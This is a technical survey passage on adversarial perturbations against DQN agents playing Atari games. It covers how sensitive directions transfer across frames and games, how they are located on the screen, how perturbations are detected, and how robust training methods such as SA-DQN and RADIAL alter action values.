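Here $\text{Score}_{\max}$ is the agent's score without a perturbation, $\text{Score}_{\text{set}}$ is its score in the setting being tested, and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is its score when it takes the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means the score doesn't drop, and an impact of 1 means it drops to $\text{Score}_{\min}$. If $\text{Score}_{\max}$ is 21 and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is −21 in Pong, a perturbation that lowers the score to 0 has an impact of 0.5.

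| Impact (Korkmaz) | Gaussian noise | Elastic-net, new for each frame | Elastic-net, one reused | Elastic-net, from another game | Carlini–Wagner, new for each frame | Carlini–Wagner, one reused | Carlini–Wagner, from another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
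| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A single reused elastic-net direction had an impact of between 0.52 and 1.0, while noise of the same length had an impact of at most 0.08. In every game except Time Pilot, the reused direction did at least as much damage as a new one for each frame. The difference was largest in James Bond, where new directions pushed the agent towards a different action in each frame. The reused direction kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In Crazy Climber, the repeated action left the agent stuck in a spot where almost any other action would have freed it. Impact therefore depends partly on how much repeating an action harms performance in a game, as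 well as on how easily the network's choice of action can be changed.

The Carlini–Wagner directions were much less consistent. When reused, they did less damage than noise in James Bond and little more than noise in Bank Heist. A direction that only just changes the action in one frame often fails to change it in the next.

The comparison with noise is also imperfect because perturbations with the same l2 norm can change individual pixels by different amounts. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 1 changes each input by about 0.006 if it is spread evenly over all 28,224 inputs, but by 0.1 if it is spread over only 100. The elastic-net directions are sparser, so they probably change individual pixels by more than the noise does. A closer control would move the same pixel changes to random positions on the screen. If the score still fell, the size of the changes would matter more than their arrangement.

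### Fixed masks

Other groups have found stronger evidence of sharing within a game by computing one perturbation from many frames. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, averaged the gradients over an episode to get a single mask, which they added to every frame. They tested it on DQN and on Rainbow, a later method that combines several improvements to DQN, using five trained agents for each of four games.

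Adding the same mask to every frame generally reduced the agents to the level of random play when the mask's root-mean-square change was about 1.5 grey levels per pixel. With a new perturbation for each frame, about 0.2 grey levels was enough. The frames therefore share a sensitive direction, but an adversary who uses only that direction needs a perturbation about seven times as large.

Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed fixed perturbations from a single recorded episode. Perturbations that were identical on all four stacked frames and changed no pixel by more than 0.01 lowered a DQN's average score from 21 to −19.8 in Pong and from 34 to 4 in Freeway. Random noise within the same limit caused no significant drop.

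They point out that Atari games are predictable and that one episode looks much like another. One of their methods, which averages gradients, changed at most 30% of the answers when they applied it to a classifier of ordinary photographs. Two frames of Pong differ mainly in the positions of a ball and two paddles, so the network's gradients are likely to differ less between them than between two photographs. Sensitive directions are therefore shared across frames partly because the game is repetitive, whatever the network has learned.

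Hussenot and colleagues also computed a separate mask for each action. These masks were visible. The one they show for Space Invaders is close to zero almost everywhere but changes some pixels by up to 75 grey levels. At each step, a Rainbow agent chose an action, and they added the mask for that action to the DQN's frame. The DQN took the chosen action more than 95% of the time and reached Rainbow's score. Each mask worked like $w_b$ in the linear proposition, raising one action's value above the others in almost any frame.

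### Pushes towards one action

Korkmaz also looked at where the changed choices went. Let $P(a,b)$ be the fraction of frames in which the agent would have taken action $a$ but took $b$ because of the perturbation. The share of changes that went to $b$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{a\neq b} P(a,b)}{\sum_{a}\sum_{a'\neq a} P(a,a')}.$$

For reused elastic-net directions, this gives 71% in Crazy Climber, 38% in Bank Heist, 35% in James Bond and 19% in Time Pilot. In Road Runner, 28% went to two actions that both move the agent left.

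Korkmaz counts a consistent shift as evidence that a direction is a feature, but does not count the lack of one as evidence that it isn't. A real feature might call for different actions in different situations.

The 71% in Crazy Climber is weaker evidence than the 35% in James Bond. A stuck agent sees nearly the same frame again and again, so the count can include the same changed decision hundreds of times. Korkmaz's action statistics fit this explanation. In Crazy Climber, most of the changes were from one action to one other, and the actions the agent would have chosen without the perturbation differed greatly from those in normal play. In James Bond, the actions it would have chosen stayed similar to those in normal play, and the perturbation changed several different actions to the same one. The frames in James Bond were therefore probably more varied.

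As a baseline, if changes were spread evenly across Road Runner's 18 actions, any two actions would together receive about 11%. The observed 28% is well above that, but the network may have a default action, one whose value is high in most frames, that it switches to under any disturbance. To check this, an experimenter could strengthen random noise until it changed as many actions as the perturbation did, then see which actions the network switched to. If most changes went to the same action, the shift would reflect the network's default rather than the pattern in the perturbation.

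### From one game to another

When Korkmaz applied elastic-net directions from one game to another, their impacts still ranged from 0.31 to 0.99. Road Runner stood out because its directions lowered scores in other games and directions from other games lowered its scores. Carlini–Wagner directions had large effects in Road Runner and Pong and a moderate effect in James Bond, but had no more effect than noise in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot.

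In half of the games, a direction from another game had about as much impact as the game's own direction, or more. In James Bond, the impact rose from 0.61 with the game's own direction to 0.91 with one from another game. This is slight evidence against the claim that the directions are features, since a pattern that helps to predict reward in one game would not normally matter more in another. It could still happen if the direction from the other game led the agent to take a more harmful action, so the impact alone doesn't rule out the claim.

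Korkmaz then added sensitive directions from ordinary networks to the input of robustly trained ones. Directions from the same game had an impact of 0.40 in Road Runner, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 1.0 in Pong. Directions from a different game had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66 respectively. The impact of noise was at most 0.06. Korkmaz concludes that robustly trained networks have "the exact same" sensitive directions as ordinary ones.

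That conclusion is too strong, because a direction that harms two networks need not be the one to which either is most sensitive, and each network may have many other harmful directions. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) later compared the main sensitive directions of the two kinds of network and described them as disjoint. Both findings can hold if robust training changes which directions a network is most sensitive to without making the old ones harmless.

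The perturbation limit $\kappa$ can also affect whether a robustly trained network appears to share a sensitivity. Tekgul and Marchal found that a robustly trained DQN kept its perfect score of 21 in Pong when a fixed perturbation changed each pixel by at most 0.01, but its score fell to −20.6 when they doubled the limit to 0.02. An ordinary DQN's score had already collapsed at 0.01.

The 2024 paper also describes the earlier transfer results as revealing an approximately linear structure in the networks. This is a weaker claim than saying that non-robust features are shared, because linearity explains why one direction can work in many frames without requiring that the direction predict anything.

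### What else the networks have in common

If a direction harms networks that have different weights and play different games, its effect can't be specific to one network. Korkmaz attributes such directions to features of the training environments, but the networks' shared design and the similar preprocessing of their frames could also explain the transfer.

Korkmaz varied the design in Pong, using Double DQNs with and without two modifications. One replays some stored steps more often during training, and the other splits the upper layers into separate estimates of the value of the situation and the merits of the actions. Directions from another game had an impact of at least 0.97 on all four combinations. But both modifications keep the convolutional layers that process the image, so this test can't rule out those layers as the cause.

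Convolutional layers apply the same small filters all over the image, and this alone can produce shared sensitivities. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, proved that the most sensitive directions for a stack of such layers are regular wave patterns, assuming that the stack has no nonlinearities and that the image wraps round at its edges. They then tested wave patterns on real image classifiers of several designs. A single pattern that changed each pixel by at most 10 grey levels altered about 40% of the answers, and at 20 grey levels it altered about 70%. They found the patterns just by trying different frequencies and checking the classifier's answers.

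Wave patterns probably don't explain Korkmaz's strongest results. A wave covers the whole image, whereas the elastic-net search favours changes to fewer pixels, and the directions it found carried over better than the Carlini–Wagner directions in four of the six games. But the classifier experiments do show that transfer between networks can result from the networks' design.

Networks can also be sensitive before training. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* proves this for a broad class of fully connected networks with random weights. These networks are close enough to linear that a small step along the gradient flips the output's sign. By perturbing each frame, Hussenot and colleagues could also make a DQN with random weights take the same action as a Rainbow agent about 90% of the time. With enough perturbation, the DQN matched Rainbow's score.

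An untrained DQN is also sensitive to small perturbations, although it has no learned features for an adversary to exploit, so sensitivity alone is not evidence of such features. To reach or approach Rainbow's score in Space Invaders, the untrained network needed perturbations of about 5 grey levels, compared with 1.5 for the trained one. Because each frame had its own perturbation, we can't tell from this experiment whether untrained networks' sensitive directions are shared across frames or games.

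Screen layout could also explain why a perturbation works across games. Many Atari games put the score near the edge of the screen and the action near the middle, and preprocessing shrinks all frames to the same size. A perturbation in the middle could interfere with the image of the player's character in several games without matching any pattern the games share. If two networks began training from the same random weights, some sensitivities left over from those weights would also match, even if the games had nothing in common.

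The sample is also small, because Korkmaz tested only six games and averaged each result over ten episodes. The standard errors are mostly below 0.1, so chance variation between episodes can't explain a gap like the one between 0.98 and 0.05 in Crazy Climber. But they don't measure how much the results would vary across newly trained networks. One of the six games can also trap the agent in a single spot, which matters more in a sample this small.

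### Do the shared directions predict reward?

A non-robust feature must be useful as well as fragile, but no experiment has tested whether Korkmaz's directions help a network predict reward. The closest test was done on image classifiers. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with universal perturbations, each of which pushes many different images towards the same class.

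A network trained on images with individual perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. One trained on images with universal perturbations classified 23.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy generally fell as Park and colleagues required each perturbation to work on more images, from 57.1% for two images to 34.3% for sixteen and 19.1% for 256. The universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks than the individual ones did.

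A direction that works on many inputs may therefore carry less useful information than one made for a single input. This weakens the argument that a direction shared across frames is a feature. The comparison isn't exact, because Park and colleagues optimised each universal perturbation over many images, while Korkmaz took a direction from one frame and found that it worked on others.

No one appears to have repeated the cross-game experiment on DQNs in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work concerns DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and carries a memory from one frame to the next. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) computed a separate perturbation for each of 600 frames and found that 32 directions accounted for over 95% of the perturbations' combined squared size. They attribute this to the encoder, which compresses the image into a much smaller internal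 state, and to the slow change from one frame to the next, neither of which requires the directions to predict reward.

A single fixed mask that could change each pixel by up to 24 grey levels lowered this agent's average Pong score only from 21 to 18. That limit was about nine times the one that had ruined a DQN's play. When Wang and colleagues recombined the 32 directions for each frame, the score fell to 3. The frames seem to share a small set of sensitive directions, but no single one works well on every frame. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the same directions work in another game.

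A useful control for the cross-game result would be to compute directions on a randomly initialized network with the same layers, then add them to a trained agent's frames. If they did as much damage as directions from a trained network, the transfer could be explained without learned features. Mirroring a direction before adding it to another game's frames would test the role of screen layout, since mirroring moves the pattern but keeps its texture. Training the networks from different starting weights would rule out shared sensitivities left over from initialization as an explanation.

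An experimenter could also easily make a rough check of whether a direction $v$ is useful. For each unaltered frame $s$, they would compute $v^\top s$, which measures how strongly the pattern is present, and test whether it predicts which action earns the most reward. If the direction harms agents in two games, the prediction would have to work in both. If the direction covers only pixels that never change, $v^\top s$ is constant and can't predict anything. A positive result would need more careful interpretation, because a direction that crosses the ball's path in Pong could predict reward simply because the ball changes $v^\top s$ as it passes.

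## Where on the screen the sensitive directions lie

A sensitive direction has one entry for every input pixel, so we can display it as an image to see which parts of the game it covers. In 2024, Korkmaz combined the gradients from many frames into a single image for Double DQNs playing Freeway, Bank Heist, Road Runner and Pong. In Pong, the image's strongest values were along the path of the agent's paddle. This image could come from a network that tracks the paddle or from one that responds to faint patterns in the same place.

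### From many gradients to one image

For each frame $s$, the aim is to find the small step that would give another action the largest lead over the current greedy action $a^*(s)$. Korkmaz approximates this lead by the cross-entropy between the greedy policy at $s$, which always picks $a^*(s)$, and the softmax policy at a nearby frame $s_g$:

$$J(s,s_g) = -\log \pi(a^*(s)|s_g) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s_g,b)/T} - \frac{Q(s_g,a^*(s))}{T}.$$

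The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the softmax favours the best action. When $T$ is small, $J$ is close to the difference in Q-value between the new best action and the old one, divided by $T$. The gradient of $J$ with respect to $s_g$, taken at $s_g = s$, points in the direction that most quickly lowers the softmax probability of the greedy action. With $T = 1$, this is the gradient whose signs Huang and colleagues used.

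The next step combines the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$ from $n$ frames. The outer product $g_i g_i^\top$ is a table whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the product of the gradient's entries $j$ and $k$. Averaging these tables gives

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^\top.$$

The shared direction $\mathcal{G}_S$ is the top eigenvector of this matrix, which is the vector $z$ of length 1 that maximises

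$$z^\top \mathcal{L}(S)\, z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z^\top g_i)^2.$$

Suppose that a screen has only two pixels and that three frames have the gradients $(2,1)$, $(-2,-1)$ and $(1,-2)$. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&4\end{pmatrix}\right] = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}9&2\\2&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

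The eigenvalues are 10/3 and 5/3, and the top eigenvector is $(2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, or about $(0.89, 0.45)$. In a plain average of the three gradients, the two opposite gradients would cancel, leaving $(1/3, -2/3)$, which is at right angles to the top eigenvector. They don't cancel in $\mathcal{L}$ because it squares every overlap.

The top eigenvector therefore doesn't work as an adversarial perturbation in every frame. In the example, a small step along $(2,1)$ weakens the greedy action in one frame and strengthens it in another. Korkmaz does not report adding $\mathcal{G}_S$ to an agent's frames and measuring the lost reward, the test used to define a sensitive direction in the 2022 experiments. Some related evidence comes from DreamerV3, where Wang and colleagues lowered a walking agent's score by 26% using 32 leading directions and by 7% using 32 random ones.

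### Do two runs give the same direction?

To compare the directions from two sets of frames, $S$ and $S'$, Korkmaz defines the feature correlation quotient,

$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{\sum_i (g_i^\top \mathcal{G}_{S'})^2}{\sum_i (g_i^\top \mathcal{G}_S)^2}.$$

Both sums run over the gradients $g_i$ from the frames in $S$. The numerator measures how well the direction from $S'$ lines up with them, and the denominator is the largest value any direction could give. The quotient therefore lies between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, the direction $(1,0)$ scores 9/10. The direction $(1,-2)/\sqrt{5}$ is at right angles to the top eigenvector but still scores 5/10, because its eigenvalue is half the largest one.

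The baseline in the table compares two runs of the same agent with nothing changed. In the other rows, $S'$ comes from a run in which every frame was altered. The momentum attack is a multi-step version of the fast gradient method.

| Correlation quotient (Korkmaz) | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second untouched run | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Momentum attack | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
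| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Elastic-net attack | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| JPEG compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Two untouched runs agree almost perfectly in Freeway but much less in Pong. If one direction accounted for nearly all the gradients, the quotient would be the squared cosine of the angle between the two runs' directions, and that angle would be about 5 degrees in Freeway and 45 degrees in Pong. Pong may instead have several directions of similar strength, and which one comes first may vary between runs. In either case, a single image describes the Pong network less well than the Freeway network.

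The low baseline also limits the comparisons in Pong. The Carlini–Wagner figure of 0.04 is far enough below 0.49 to suggest a real change. But compressed frames score the same as a second untouched run, so their figure is not evidence of a change.

Korkmaz attributes the drop below the baseline to the alterations bringing out different non-robust features. But an agent that receives altered frames also plays differently and reaches different situations. A fairer comparison would compute the gradients on the same situations with and without the alteration. Rotation also moves objects to different pixels, so the quotient would fall even if the network responded to the same objects exactly as before.

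### The paddle's path and other places

In Pong's untouched frames, the entries of $\mathcal{G}_S$ are largest in the middle of the region where the agent's paddle moves up and down, and they change sign at that region's boundary. Compressed frames give a similar image with the signs reversed. The reversal has no meaning, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. Rotation, blurring and changes in brightness and contrast move the largest entries to other parts of the screen.

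The image highlights the paddle's path and not the ball, possibly because the method gives more weight to features that stay in one place. Suppose the ball is on different pixels in each of 1,000 frames, and the gradient in every frame has a component of length 1 on the ball and a component of length 0.1 on the paddle's column, always in the same pattern. The column contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the average squared overlap, while each ball position contributes only 1/1,000. The top eigenvector would therefore lie mostly on the column, even though the network was ten times more sensitive to the ball in every frame.

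The maps in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* are made differently, by turning one pixel black at a time. If this changes the greedy action, the map records how much worse the new action is according to the network's Q-values for the original frame. For an ordinary network playing Bank Heist, the map highlights the fuel gauge, which makes sense because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In Freeway, it highlights the area where the agent plays.

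In Road Runner, the map highlights a part of the screen that the agent can't reach. Those pixels may still matter, just as a Pong player needs to see the ball on the opponent's side of the court. These maps are a poor guide to faint perturbations because the method turns pixels black, which changes nothing if a pixel is already black and a lot if it is bright.

### Tighter patches after robust training

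Korkmaz also applied the eigenvector method to robustly trained networks. Their sensitive directions were concentrated in much tighter patches than those of ordinary networks, and in different places.

The pixel-by-pixel maps also became more concentrated. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* measures this by dividing a map's l1 norm by its l2 norm. If $k$ pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter, the ratio is $\sqrt{k}$. In Pong the ratio fell from 49.8 to 1.95, which is like going from about 2,480 equally important pixels to four. In Bank Heist the equivalent pixel count fell from 1,475 to 24.

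The evidence that the patches moved is less consistent. In the pixel-by-pixel maps for Bank Heist, the ordinary and robust networks have similar patterns only a few pixels apart. Korkmaz judged from images of the eigenvector patches that they were disjoint, and didn't report a correlation quotient between an ordinary network and a robust one.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) draws on work in which the gradients of robustly trained image classifiers follow structures people can see, so we might expect the patches to lie on visible objects. Korkmaz doesn't identify what the game draws at the new patches. In Freeway, the robust network's pixel-by-pixel map is a regular grid. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* suggests that robust training separates the sensitive pixels from those relevant to good play, but the grid might also come from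 the fixed spacing at which convolutional filters sample the image.

In two of the three games tested, Road Runner and Freeway, sensitivity, measured by the squared length of the gradient, also varied more over time in the robust network than in the ordinary one. Korkmaz interprets these swings as jumps to extreme instability, but they could come from changes in the action gap. With two actions and $T = 1$, the gradient of $J$ is proportional to the softmax probability of the other action. If the gap falls from 5 to 0.01, this probability rises from 0.007 to 0.5, and the squared length grows about 5,500-fold even if the gradients of the Q-values don't change. The plots also show standardised values, so a large swing doesn't necessarily mean that the robust network was ever more sensitive than the ordinary one.

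### How far a gradient can be trusted

Kos and Song map an A3C agent's actions in only a small region around one Pong frame, extending about 0.08 in l2 norm along each axis. Their fast-gradient perturbation of 0.001 per pixel has an l2 norm of 0.042, so it stays within this region. The agent's most common action changes repeatedly there, so the gradient at the centre can't be used to predict the action throughout the region.

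Many of these changes probably don't matter for play. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent's score, even though its typical l2 norm is 0.48, six times the distance from the centre of the map to its edge. Kos and Song also retrained the agent on noisy or perturbed frames. The retrained agent was more resistant to the fast gradient sign method, but its map looked even more fragmented, so fragmentation is not a good measure of how vulnerable an agent is.

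Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, use the way the loss curves around a frame to detect perturbations. Let $J(s)$ be the cross-entropy with the greedy action at the observed frame as the label. They take a small step $\eta$ based on the signs of the gradient and compare the loss there with a straight-line prediction:

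$$\mathcal{K}(s,\eta) = J(s+\eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla_s J(s)^\top \eta\big].$$

(They call this quantity $\mathcal{L}$, which here already stands for the averaged matrix.) The quantity is negative if the loss curves downwards along the step. It was generally negative on untouched frames and higher on perturbed ones. They record its average and spread during normal play, then flag any frame whose value is too far from the average.

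Their explanation is that an adversary searches for a frame that minimises a loss plus a penalty for distance from the original. At its minimum, this sum can't curve downwards in any direction. If the loss had a curvature of −5 and the penalty a curvature of 2, the sum would have a curvature of −3 and the search could still lower it. The search can therefore stop only where the loss curves downwards by no more than the penalty curves upwards. Training adjusts the network's weights, not the pixels, so it doesn't impose this limit on untouched frames.

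The negative values on unperturbed frames are also evidence against the network being strictly linear, because the loss could never curve downwards if every Q-value were a linear function of the pixels.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of untouched frames, the method detected at least 99% of fast-gradient perturbations in all seven games tested. It detected between 71% and 99% of Carlini–Wagner perturbations, including 85% in Pong. When the adversary also tried to lower $\mathcal{K}$, detection fell to between 38% in Seaquest and 85% in Road Runner. At fifteen decisions a second, this threshold produces a false alarm about every seven seconds.

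The explanation based on minima can't be complete. It applies most directly to the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net searches, which minimise a sum of this kind, but their perturbations were harder to detect than those from a single gradient step. The size of the perturbation may also matter. The method also can't distinguish fragile features from errors, because the argument about minima applies to whatever the search exploits.

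### Two readings of the paddle region

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) computes averaged gradient products for classifiers of face photographs and finds that the top eigenvector of the averaged matrix highlights features relevant to tasks such as detecting glasses. But *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that networks with different hidden representations can have the same averaged matrix, so we can't tell from the image of the paddle region how the network represents that region.

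The paddle's position is a causal variable, since moving the paddle changes whether it meets the ball. A network could use this position and still be sensitive to faint changes all along the paddle's path. Imagine that the paddle is eight pixels tall, 0.5 brighter than its background, and moves in a column of 84 pixels. A simple way to find its centre is to multiply each pixel's brightness above the background by its height relative to the middle of the column, add the results and divide by 8 × 0.5 = 4. If an adversary lightens every pixel in the upper half by 0.001 and darkens every pixel in the lower half by the same amount, the estimated position rises by

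$$\frac{0.001 \times 1{,}764}{4} \approx 0.44 \text{ pixels},$$

where 1,764 is the sum of the pixels' distances from the middle. Most of this shift comes from pixels where there is no paddle.

Reliance on fragile texture could produce a similar image. Pong's background is flat, but shrinking each frame to 84 by 84 pixels can leave intermediate greys at the paddle's ends, and their shades depend on the paddle's exact position. A network that relied on these shades would be using a non-robust feature to track a causal variable, the paddle's position. The network's response to the column could also contain learned errors that never affected ordinary play.

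Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) give another reason for caution in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They trained image classifiers on pictures with a handwritten digit in one half, chosen at random, and an uninformative pattern in the other. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, because each half contained the digit in some pictures, whereas those of robustly trained networks highlighted only the digit. An ordinary DQN could likewise be sensitive to an empty part of the paddle's path because the paddle is there in other frames.

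Saliency maps have the same limitation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) pairs them with tests of behaviour because the maps alone can't establish that an agent uses a feature. For the Pong result, a useful first step would be to align the gradients from different frames to the paddle's current position before averaging them. Sensitivity to the greys at the paddle's ends would then form two sharp spots, while the simple position estimate would still produce a broad band along the column.

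## What training against perturbations does to the action values

Training a DQN to resist perturbations should lower its score only slightly if its sensitivity to them comes from errors in its action values, and more if it comes from its reliance on faint patterns that help to predict reward. We can test this by comparing the scores of ordinary and robustly trained DQNs in the unperturbed game.

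The first attempts added perturbed frames to the agent's memory. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested Behzadan and Munir's version, which perturbs half of the training frames. The agent scored 10.1 in Pong without an attack, compared with 21 for an ordinary DQN, and it still lost every point under attack. Later methods change the loss instead.

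### A penalty for changing the greedy action

Zhang and colleagues describe the agent and its adversary as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ contains the observations that the adversary may show instead. In their Atari experiments, this set contains every frame that differs from $s$ by at most 1/255 at each pixel, which is one grey level. If the agent takes action $\pi(\hat s)$ when it sees $\hat s$, the lowest value that an adversary can force satisfies

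$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \Big[ r\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde V(s')\big]\Big].$$

The next state $s'$ still follows from the true state $s$.

An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail when an adversary alters what the agent observes. Their example has three states and two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other earns a reward of 1 in the remaining two. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always chooses correctly has a value of 100. If the adversary may show any state as any other, it can make this agent choose wrongly every time, which reduces the value to 0. An agent that ignores its observations and chooses at random has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. This adversary is much more powerful than one that can change each pixel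 by only a single grey level.

They also prove that the loss to the worst adversary is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|r|$$

times the largest change that a perturbation can cause in the agent's action probabilities. For a DQN, this change is 0 if the greedy action stays the same everywhere and 1 if it flips anywhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, a single possible flip raises the limit to 19,802, although no agent could lose more than 200. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prevent every flip, but it can't distinguish a harmful flip from a harmless one.

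The resulting method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\neq a^*}\,Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*),\;-c\Big\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the greedy action in the unperturbed frame, and $c$ is a small positive constant. Training searches for the permitted frame in which another action's value is highest relative to the value of $a^*$. The penalty reaches its minimum only when the value of $a^*$ exceeds that of every other action by at least $c$ in every permitted frame.

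This can require a larger action gap than the game has. Suppose the Pong values of 0.71 for up, 0.70 for stay and 0.66 for down are exactly right, and $c$ is 0.1. Even without a perturbation, up leads by only 0.01. If the ordinary loss counts squared errors in all three values equally, the network can reach the full lead of 0.1 with the least squared error by outputting about 0.757 for up and 0.657 for both stay and down. This lowers the penalty by 0.09 and adds only 0.004 to the sum of squared errors, so it reduces the total loss even if the penalty has a weight of only 0.1. The agent still moves up, but its values for the other two actions are now equal.

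### Bounds on what a perturbation can do

The penalty depends on the worst perturbation of each frame, which is hard to find. A gradient search finds a damaging perturbation but may miss a worse one. Another approach is to compute an upper limit on the damage, which may be more than any perturbation actually does. RADIAL, the method introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), does this with interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest possible value of every unit from the pixels to the outputs.

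Take a tiny network with two pixels, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, each of which may change by 0.1. Two hidden units feed two action values. (The hidden units would output zero if their sums were negative, but that can't happen here.)

| | Unperturbed | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
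| $Q(\text{up}) = h_1 + h_2$ | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| $Q(\text{down}) = h_1 - h_2$ | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The interval bounds allow the value of up to fall to 0.6 while the value of down rises to 0.8, so they can't guarantee that the agent moves up, even though no permitted change makes it move down. The bounds are loose because they treat the hidden units as independent. Both units are lowest when $x_1$ is dark, but $h_1$ reaches its minimum only when $x_2$ is also dark, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is light, so the two can't reach their minimums together. More layers usually make the bounds looser, and for ordinary DQNs they don't guarantee any of the actions.

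RADIAL penalises the overlap between the bounds. If $a$ is the action taken, $D(y) = \max(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y))$ is its lead over another action $y$, and lines above and below $Q$ mark its upper and lower bounds, the added loss for one frame is

$$\sum_y D(y)\cdot\max\Big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac12 D(y)\Big).$$

When the action taken is up, the lead in the tiny network is 0.6. The second factor is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the frame adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the loss.

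In the Pong example, the lead between up and stay is only 0.01, so RADIAL penalizes even a large overlap only slightly. It therefore allows a perturbation to swap two actions of nearly equal value, whereas SA-DQN requires the same lead of $c$ whether or not a swap would matter. But RADIAL uses the network's own values to determine which swaps are harmless, so it depends on those values being roughly right.

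### Average error and worst-case error

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness need not cost any score. They assume that a permitted perturbation never changes which action is truly best:

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every } \hat s \in B(s).$$

Under this consistency assumption, an agent that always takes the best action for what it sees acts the same way with or without the perturbation, so the adversary can't lower its score. No agent can do better under attack than the best agent does when there is no attack, so the ordinary optimal policy is already the most robust one. Zhang and colleagues' three-state example doesn't contradict this, because its adversary can show the agent a state that calls for a different action, which the assumption rules out.

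Li and colleagues prove that exceptions to the assumption can occur only close to states where two actions tie or where $Q^*$ jumps, and they regard such states as rare. Ties may be common in Pong, where some buttons have the same effect, but swapping tied actions doesn't lower the expected return. More fundamentally, the game never produces most perturbed frames, so $Q^*$ is undefined for them until someone decides which situation they depict. If we decide that a frame altered by one grey level still depicts the original situation, the assumption is true by definition. For larger changes, whether it holds depends on the game.

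*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the best choice depends on how well the agent can see. An agent has to cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in fog. An agent trained for fog would lose some reward on clear days, even if it used no fragile features. Changing an Atari frame by one grey level obscures much less than fog does, so the consistency assumption is more plausible there.

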